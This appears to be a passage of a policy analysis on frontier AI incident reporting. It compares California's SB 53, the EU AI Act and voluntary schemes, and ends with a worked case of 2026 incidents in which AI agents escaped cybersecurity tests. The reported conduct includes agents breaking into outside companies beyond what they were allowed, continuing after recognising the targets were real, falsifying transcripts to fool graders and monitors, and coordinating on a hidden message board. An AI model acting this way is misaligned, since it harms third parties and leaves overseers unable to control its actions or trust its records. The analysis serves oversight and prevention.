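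| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Model, dates, harm, chain of events, response, cause | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
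| EU, Article 73 | The same list without cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | System and version, dates, likely cause | National market surveillance authority |

Illinois also requires incident reports, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state's law as part of an emerging consensus that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

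The EU's reports should be more useful to an analyst than California's because they come in stages. A company that signs the Code sends a first report quickly, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form at first requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report. But the form doesn't define an incident's "end date", which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

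The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that reports under Article 73 should give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably bring in few reports before then.

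Reports to the American states could also stop. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the three states' incident reporting rules with federal ones. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that the bill's ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down its transparency duties. SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, even if the federal standard doesn't require reports to California.

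### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The deception category is the nearest match, because some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their actions. The exception for evaluations might not apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. But the deception also has to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgement with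 confidence. A developer that is unsure can therefore stay silent and have a reasonable defence.

The incident might also have been exempt from reporting because of the model's training compute. SB 53 covers only incidents that involve models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public information doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible was above that limit. LawAI expects that as training becomes more efficient, developers will build models below the limit that are more capable than today's best.

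An aviation law written like SB 53 would have required a report on the TWA crash, but not on United's earlier near miss.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, though it is debatable whether EU law required this. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and the only listed harm that might fit is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. They give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

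The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. LawAI thinks the clearest reason for a report was that the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. An incident involving only unreleased models might go unreported.

OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. If so, the EU's wider definition has so far led to reports only when the company chose to interpret it broadly.

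### What OpenAI, Senator Wiener and the governor's experts proposed

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would close a gap, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to look for one. A monitoring requirement alone wouldn't oblige developers to report what they found, and automated monitoring would miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

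Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and OpenAI had opposed it. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own. That requirement might well have covered the Hugging Face incident, though lawyers could have disputed whether the incident demonstrably increased the risk.

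On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the resulting report on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. On reporting, it recommends that the state:

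- require developers to report more kinds of safety incident
- cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees

These recommendations come from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends licensing independent auditors and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, may have to decide whether to sign them.

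Widening the definition of a critical safety incident matters more than shortening the deadline, because a 48-hour limit would not have produced a report on the Hugging Face intrusion if it still fell outside the definition. An earlier first report will also contain less, since a company may need weeks to reconstruct what its agents did. The shorter deadline would therefore work best with compulsory follow-up reports, as in the EU's Code.

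LawAI has proposed defining a reportable incident as any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, any case where a model circumvents its developer's controls, any autonomous cyberattack or any damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not harm follows. A company can observe these events, so it wouldn't have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report. The duty would include near misses and apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computing power went into them.

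The drawback is volume, because a model in training might get around some minor control thousands of times. If each time counted as an incident under the law, regulators could miss the serious cases. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A regulator could reasonably record the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, even though about 700 agents took part. The right count would be less clear if the same agents had attacked 50 companies over two months.

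Developers may also become more cautious about what they write down. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that Newsom released the recommendations. SB 53 lets Bonta's office both handle incident reports and seek penalties, and it has no equivalent of the FAA waiver that encourages pilots to report to NASA. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this is a weaker assurance than the FAA's.

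### Voluntary channels

SB 53 does not require security researchers, ordinary users or companies that build on frontier models to report incidents, but several voluntary channels accept or plan to accept their reports.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal closest to NASA's system. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn affected organisations, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish guidance. No single company or part of the industry would control its findings.

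The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model and describes it as a way to analyse accidents, although it covers only lesser events. The distinction would matter for SAFE because a company facing a lawsuit over a serious incident has much more reason to stay silent than one that stopped an agent before it did serious harm. The announcement names five companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026.

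FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system, whether or not the flaw has caused harm. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, explain that a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. A researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in the forms.

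FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form, which has up to 30 fields and shows people only the questions relevant to their case. Six fields are required, more than SB 53 requires from a company reporting a death caused by its model. The software then suggests which developers, security agencies and public databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. For now only a few organisations accept reports directly, so most users have to download the report and send it themselves.

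The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common reporting framework for AI incidents that governments and companies can adopt. Those filing reports state whether the AI system caused the harm directly or contributed to it, and can choose from categories such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance. They also describe how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and which groups suffered harm. This information would help an analyst compare cases, but the OECD defines an incident by actual harm, so near misses don't count. The OECD's own incident monitor finds cases in news reports.

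The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. This is the widest definition of the four, and the entries are public. But the database depends largely on what journalists and volunteers notice. It hosts several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to every incident.

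### How many reports have arrived, and who reads them

Cal OES takes reports through a portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The portal's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't list how many reports have arrived or how many people read them. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If most of these resembled the Hugging Face intrusion, few or none would have met SB 53's threshold, and the state would have learned of them from the companies' public statements or the news.

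In Europe, the AI Office reads reports on general-purpose models. The public knows about the Hugging Face report because OpenAI disclosed it, and the AI Office may have received others.

How Cal OES triages its reports is still open to influence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, now works at Cal OES.

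From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. The first report may be vague, because so few companies train frontier models that even a short description could reveal which one was involved. The yearly report also has to cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous one. Its figures would therefore leave out developers' reports still awaiting review and reports from the public that Cal OES chose not to review.

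## Which analysis practices carry over to AI incident reports

Aviation and drug regulators developed their methods for thousands of reporters and, in medicine, millions of reports. Only a handful of companies have to report frontier AI incidents, and together they may send a regulator a few dozen reports a year. They also replace their models every few months, so an analyst may still be studying a model after its developer has withdrawn it. But developers have logs, which can record a model's actions in far more detail than a doctor's report form records the course of an illness.

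*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time. The verdicts in this table are therefore judgements based on how each practice works, not on trial results.

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality | Not yet | Hundreds of reports from many independent sources |
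| Screening by two readers | Yes | Readers judge separately and ask how close the event came to serious harm |
| Callbacks | Yes | The regulator can demand answers, and the developer keeps its logs |
| Shared coding | Yes | Few categories, with old reports recoded when the categories change |
| Barrier scoring | Partly | Reports say which safeguards failed and which held |
| Duplicate matching | Yes, by hand | Every report names the model version |
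| Denominators | Yes, perhaps better than in medicine | Developers supply usage figures for each version |
| Causality assessment | Reruns yes, point scales mostly no | The developer preserves the model and its set-up |
| Confidential reporting | For individuals, but much less for companies | The recipient is independent of the regulator and the employer |

### Disproportionality with 40 reports

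Suppose a regulator has 40 reports after its first year, 10 of them from Developer A. Eight of the 40 describe an AI agent using someone's password without permission, and four of those eight came from Developer A.

| | Unauthorised password use | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Other developers | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Password incidents make up 40% of Developer A's reports and 13% of the others', so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3.0, above the usual threshold of 2. But Developer A has only two more password incidents than expected, four instead of two (10 × 8 ÷ 40). The information component is log₂(4.5 ÷ 2.5), or about 0.85, with a lower bound near −0.9, so the data are compatible with Developer A having only about half as many password incidents as expected. Chance alone would give Developer A four or more of the eight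 incidents about 9% of the time, so an analyst who checked 25 similar pairs of developer and incident type should expect about two such results.

The four reports may not be independent. If they all describe one fault in one model version and the analyst counts it once, the PRR falls to 1.1. Developer A may also search its logs more carefully than its rivals do, in which case its diligence would make it look the most dangerous. If a rival reported 20 more password incidents, Developer A's PRR would drop from 3.0 to 0.8, although its models had not changed.

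If the proportions stayed the same, the lower bound of the information component would rise above 0 at about 130 reports. A law that covered near misses might bring in that many. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, though the ratio may be different for AI. But if the extra reports came from the same few companies, one company's reporting policy could still distort every comparison.

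Users and deployers, the businesses that build products on the models, would be a better source of reports. Wei and Heim's longer 2025 version of the paper cites a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Requiring deployers to pass on serious complaints would therefore probably bring in more reports than a government hotline. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could file reports too, with filters to stop them from flooding the system with worthless ones.

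More reports don't help much if they come from a biased source. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the AI Incident Database when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, mostly from the media. That is enough to calculate ratios, but a high ratio for a famous chatbot might show only that journalists write about it often. Frequent model releases also leave fewer reports for each version. If 1,200 reports a year cover six developers with three model versions each, the average version has only 67. For now, an analyst would learn more from spending a week reading all 40 reports, at an hour each, than from calculating ratios.

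### Screening, callbacks and coding

Two readers can feasibly screen every report at this scale. If each spends two hours on a report, 40 reports take them 160 hours together, or about a month of one person's time. The readers should write down their judgements before comparing them, so that the second doesn't follow the first.

Reviewers also need to consider more than whether an incident broke a rule. The FAA's reviewers dismissed 874 alerts near Washington after focusing on whether anyone had broken one. A reviewer who asks only whether an AI incident meets the legal definition could wrongly dismiss it too.

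*Trust but Verify* predicts that AI incidents will become more frequent. California should therefore test its triage rules while its staff can still read every report. They could apply a proposed rule to all the reports and check which serious cases it would have missed, which isn't possible for an agency with millions of reports.

Callbacks may be even more useful for AI than for aviation, because a developer can consult its logs while a pilot often has to rely on memory. The analyst could ask what the agent did, whether anyone had changed its task or permissions, who approved any change and which safeguards were running. Sidhu and colleagues list similar technical and organisational details that investigators need. Bommasani and colleagues suggest requiring more documentation for more severe incidents, so that companies would not have to write a long report on every minor one.

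SB 53 doesn't let California require companies to answer follow-up questions, so the companies with the most to hide can ignore them. Wei and Heim note that anonymity can also make follow-up difficult or impossible. NASA can no longer contact a pilot once it returns the identification strip. An AI regulator should keep the company's contact details, because a similar incident a year later could raise new questions about the first.

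For coding, Sidhu and colleagues think a database can usefully apply several schemes at once, since one may classify causes and another harms. But coders still have to apply each scheme consistently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, gives them written rules for this. Coders record where the harm first arose:

- in the system's own output or behaviour, such as a chatbot's false accusation against someone
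- in the way people used the system, such as a scammer's use of a working voice cloner
- in wider society, for harms that exist only in aggregate

Another rule bars coders from copying the "purpose" field from existing databases, because in misuse cases that field often contains the misuser's aim instead of the product's intended purpose.

Categories based on technology age quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A regulator with 40 reports can recode them all in a few days, but recoding Europe's 2.5 million aviation records would be a huge job. It would help if regulators used the same categories from the start. Wei and Heim report that in US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

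### Barrier scoring for near misses

Suppose two AI agents try to leave their test environments. A network filter stops the first before it reaches the internet. The second breaks into another company's server and stops only because an engineer there notices it. Nobody is hurt in either case, so a law based on harm would treat the two alike. European aviation's method would rank the second as far more serious because all of the developer's own barriers failed.

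That ranking carries over to AI incidents, but aviation's numerical weights don't, because they assume fairly independent barriers and AI safeguards can fail together. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the same text might mislead both copies. Unlike terrain, which can't disable a ground proximity alarm, an agent may also switch off its own monitoring.

The worst likely accident is also harder to estimate for AI incidents. The number of seats on an airliner roughly limits how many people aboard could die, but an analyst could imagine a way for almost any AI escape to lead to a catastrophe. A more reasonable estimate would consider only the systems and permissions the agent had reached or could easily have reached.

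Analysts should record which safeguard stopped the incident and which others remained, but they shouldn't score the answers. SB 53 doesn't require developers to supply this information.

### One failure in many deployments

Suppose an update to a coding agent causes it to delete databases at 30 companies. The developer files one report, 12 of the companies file their own, and newspapers publish 50 articles. An analyst can match the reports and articles by hand if they include the model version and the date. Deciding whether to count one incident or 30 is harder, and Sidhu and colleagues leave that question open.

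The analyst could keep one record of the failure, with the model version and the cause, and link it to a separate record of each company's loss. The analyst would count all 30 losses when measuring harm, but should usually count one failure when looking for patterns across developers, because all 30 agents had the same fault. Thirty patients with jaundice provide more independent evidence, since their bodies, illnesses and other medicines differ. Still, if the agents were doing 30 very different jobs, the repeated failures would show that the fault didn't depend on one unusual task.

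After matching reports of the same incident, the analyst should keep all of them, because each may add information. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% from other sources. When an AI agent deletes a database, the developer may know which commands the agent ran, while only the customer knows that the database held hospital appointments.

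### Usage figures as denominators

Gailmard and colleagues warn that reports can't show how large a risk is without figures on how often people use a model and what kinds of prompts they give it. AI developers could supply better figures than drug regulators usually get, because the developers' servers handle each request.

Suppose an old and a new version of an agent have six reports each, and customers gave the old version 300 million tasks and the new one 60 million. The rates are then 2 and 10 reports per 100 million tasks. If both versions were equally risky, the chance that at least six of the 12 reports would concern the new one would be below 1%. These 12 reports are therefore stronger evidence of a difference than the 40 reports in the earlier table.

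The new version isn't necessarily more dangerous. The developer might have improved its monitoring, or customers might have started giving the agent harder tasks. The regulator also has to define a "task", since one could take five seconds and another five days. Incidents during internal tests need a separate count of test runs. And if a developer lets people download a model and run it on their own computers, nobody knows the total number of tasks.

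### Rerunning an incident

Doctors can rarely justify giving a patient the suspected drug again, but engineers can often recreate an AI incident in a sealed copy of the original environment and change one detail at a time. If an agent breaks out in 12 of 1,000 runs with its original instructions, but in only one of 1,000 after engineers delete a sentence from them, that sentence probably contributed to the incident.

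Failing to reproduce the incident is much weaker evidence, because models don't always respond to the same input in the same way. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 200, engineers who try 100 runs have a 61% chance of never seeing the problem. They need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, for example because a simulated hospital network might have no patient names or unrealistically tidy files. To reduce this effect, engineers can give the model the original log up to the moment before it misbehaved and let it continue from there. This still can't reproduce how outside people and websites would have responded, so even hundreds of harmless reruns don't prove that the model is safe.

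Developers would also have to preserve the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, since they may soon replace all four. The EU AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, providers must inform the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in ways that could affect later findings about the incident's cause. Frontier AI laws could require developers to keep an untouched copy of the system and experiment on another.

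The Naranjo scale mainly assesses whether a drug caused an adverse event. An agent's log will often show whether the agent caused an incident, but the analyst still has to find out why it acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, while public databases mostly hold high-level information. Its framework covers the system (such as its training data), the context (such as the tools the agent could use), and errors (such as misunderstanding a request). This is closer to an air crash investigation, which can find several causes, than to scoring one suspected drug. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* says an investigative safety board could do this work for significant incidents.

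Drug-style assessment suits some user reports. If a man becomes severely depressed after months of talking to a chatbot, the log records the conversation but not what else was happening in his life. Nobody could ethically repeat the experience to see whether he became ill again. The analyst would have to weigh the timing and other potential causes, and might only be able to rate the chatbot's role as "possible".

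### Confidentiality when only a few companies report

Removing names from incident reports may protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. When NASA removes an airline's name from a report, the pilot could be any of thousands. If only five companies train frontier models, a reader guessing at random would have a one-in-five chance of naming the developer. Mentioning that the incident involved an unreleased coding agent might identify the company, but omitting that detail could make the report useless to other developers.

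A regulator should therefore protect companies mainly by restricting who sees the full reports, as Europe does in aviation, and publish general lessons. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, proposes confidential reports and public lessons, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The company involved could correct mistakes or point out security risks, but it wouldn't decide alone whether publication was safe.

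Individual employees and outside testers are closer to the pilots who write to NASA. An independent organization that received their reports could hide their names from the developer and the regulator. But if only three engineers saw an incident, their employer could probably guess who reported it, so these reporters also need protection from retaliation.

### The case for an independent recipient

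Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely both encourage companies to share lessons and hold them responsible for harm, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports, so they suggest that regulators may need separate systems for the two goals. An agency with no power to punish can win more trust, as NASA did. It may also be more willing to ask for reports than a regulator that fears looking bad because of them.

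However, Wei and Heim doubt that NASA's system would work for AI. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete intensely and already share little technical information. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run the airlines' own reporting programmes.

Accascina points out that SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI security reports, would have no public body in the role NASA plays in aviation reporting. The participating organisations would run it, with governments as "non-controlling observers".

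Gailmard and colleagues propose mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser ones. They suggest a safe harbour that would protect companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. Companies that report could also receive technical help or combined data from across the industry. These benefits might attract a small developer, but a large one with its own security team would probably value them less.

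### Would companies be buying immunity?

A reader of Accascina's article objected that lawmakers would struggle to justify giving AI companies the kind of immunity pilots get. The reader added that air traffic controllers can see a stray plane without a report, while an AI oversight body may know only what companies tell it. This is a serious weakness because pilots have good reason to report mistakes that someone else may already have noticed, whereas a developer confident that nobody else will find out gains little from a waiver. A safe harbour would therefore work best alongside inspections, reports from outsiders and penalties for hiding incidents.

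A pilot's waiver is also much narrower than full immunity, and it doesn't stop lawsuits. Waiving SB 53's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, would be only a small loss to the public, but it would give large developers little reason to report. Protection from lawsuits would be far more attractive to them, but it could leave victims to pay for the harm.

One compromise would be to stop courts from using the report itself while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The physicians were predicting their own behavior, though, and companies might behave differently. Wei and Heim also warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records, so the law would have to require developers to keep their logs.

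The safe harbour could be limited to near misses, while reports of actual harm remained mandatory. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. The safe harbour's terms would have to be precise, because companies use loopholes. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the attacker had also taken the encryption key.

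"Inadvertent" would be especially hard to define. A pilot who mishears a controller has made an honest mistake, but a developer that turns off safeguards for a test has chosen to take a risk, even if it did not intend its agent to attack anyone. The law could deny protection if the developer had already seen a similar escape and had not fixed the cause, much as the FAA denies pilots a second waiver within five years of a violation.

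## A worked case: AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed AI agents reaching the internet from a research environment that should have blocked them. About six weeks later, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since admitted that their models also broke into outside companies during tests of their hacking skills.

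In many of these tests, a model has to break into a computer on a sealed network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some safeguards to measure what their models could do without them. Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, runs such tests for several developers.

The facts in the table come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

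| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 11–13 July | Three incidents, the earliest in April | Unclear | May |
| Detected | By Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | By Anthropic on 24 July, in a search of old test records | Unclear | Unclear; Irregular told the affected developers in late July |
| Disclosed | 21 July | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September |
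| Affected | Hugging Face's servers, passwords and keys, and private code | Three organisations | One unnamed company | Three unnamed companies |
| Stated cause | Impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents | Irregular's test environment was open to the internet after a misunderstanding | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Unintended internet access in Irregular's test |

Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists reported them. Google had presumably known of its case for about seven weeks by then. It said it had no need to announce the case because its safety checks had worked as intended.

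Anthropic's three incidents involved different models, which behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | Damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of customer or business data | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but continued |
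| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Access to a company's application | Stopped |

### Triage

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. It had already reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A drug regulator would reject a report with no suspected product, but an AI regulator should accept such a report, because the victim may notice an attack before the developer does. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It did not discover until 20 July that files its agents had left behind contained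 Hugging Face passwords.

OpenAI had already misjudged several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal server had crashed, they found that agents had made themselves its administrators. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Staff had fixed the flaw they found, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another.

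It would be a mistake for analysts to sort reports only by harm. Anthropic's incidents did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, so analysts would read those reports later, even though the fault could have led to another break-in the same day. Anthropic had stopped its own tests, but other developers might still have been using Irregular's.

### Questions for a callback

In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), an NPR reporter calls Meta's statement very brief and vague. An analyst would need answers from all four developers and from Irregular.

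| Who | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Which developers used the faulty environments, and when? | Identifies everyone else who may have had an incident |
| Meta | What did the model change in the other company's systems? | Separates access from damage |
| Google | Which records show that the model stopped on its own? | Tests Google's main defence |
| Anthropic | When did each incident happen, and what was the fictional company called? | Allows a comparison with Google's case |
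| OpenAI | Whom did the team that noticed the agents in May tell? | Shows where the warning got lost |

Irregular's answer would be the most valuable, because it could reveal incidents that no developer had found.

### Coding and counting

The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries on Meta's breach, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's systems and classes this as harm to property. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage. Anyone counting entries would therefore find two breaches, only one of them harmful. Separate fields for access, changes and losses would make such contradictions easier to spot.

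News reports are a poor basis for coding incidents too. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* describes four break-ins at three companies. It seems to have split one case in two, since Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says the company whose password Gemini guessed was the one that shared the fictional target's name.

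Recording Irregular as the contractor for the Hugging Face intrusion would be a more serious error. ETV Bharat links OpenAI's disclosed breakout to Irregular, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular were separate. The coder should also record whether the agents broke through a barrier, as OpenAI's did, or the barrier was missing, because "escaped from a test" would cover both and they need different repairs.

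The four developers' main disclosures cover eight organisations, or fewer if two developers' models broke into the same one. The incidents may have only two underlying causes: OpenAI's agents defeated its network controls, and Irregular's tests were open to the internet.

### A barrier score

European aviation assigns severity letters based on how many people could have died, so the letters don't fit these incidents. A simpler score is the number of the developer's own barriers that held. The table uses three barriers: isolation from the internet, the model's own restraint, and monitoring that could have stopped the test in time.

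| Incident | Isolation | Restraint | Monitoring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Broken | Failed | Failed | 0 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Missing | Failed | Failed | 0 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Missing | Failed | Failed | 0 |
| Anthropic, research model | Missing | Held, but late | Failed | 1 |
| Google | Missing | Held, but late, according to Google | Unclear | 1 or 2 |
| Meta | Missing | Unclear | Unclear | 0 to 2 |

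Anthropic's research model and Google's Gemini stopped only after they had broken in, and the score counts this as restraint. If restraint counted only when it prevented a break-in, the research model's score would fall to 0 and Gemini's to 0 or 1. The score also doesn't account for scale, so four runs of Opus 4.7 score the same as hundreds of OpenAI agents.

Outsiders provided some of the barriers that worked. PyPI, the public library where Mythos 5 had published its package, removed it after about an hour. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July, but many of them had already stopped early on 12 July. The reason is unknown, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. If those runs reached a time limit, luck may have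 helped to contain the attack.

### Why the agents attacked real companies

Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and says this led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That reasonably describes how the models got out, but a mistaken belief can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. In two of the four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

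Anthropic found the six runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500, but to calculate the risk that Claude attacks outsiders, an analyst would need to know how many of the runs had an open connection and gave the model some reason to use it.

OpenAI published stronger evidence. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them work longer. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early.

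OpenAI also ran a new test after the incident and found that the models' tendency to attack outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers' models get. OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

Google and Meta have made much less evidence public. An analyst could accept that the open connection made their incidents possible, but should classify any explanation of the models' behavior as "conditional", the WHO-UMC category for cases that need more data.

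### What METR added to OpenAI's account

METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents gave others assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

| | OpenAI's report | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
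| Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| Did agents falsify records? | They tried, but no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | Yes, in small trials in at least 96 transcripts |
| Earlier warnings | Described | Mostly out of scope |
| Role of training | Some training runs had rewarded similar behaviour | Out of scope |

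The disagreement over motive matters for prevention. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as METR's investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't included that check. Hiding the solutions better might therefore not have prevented the attack.

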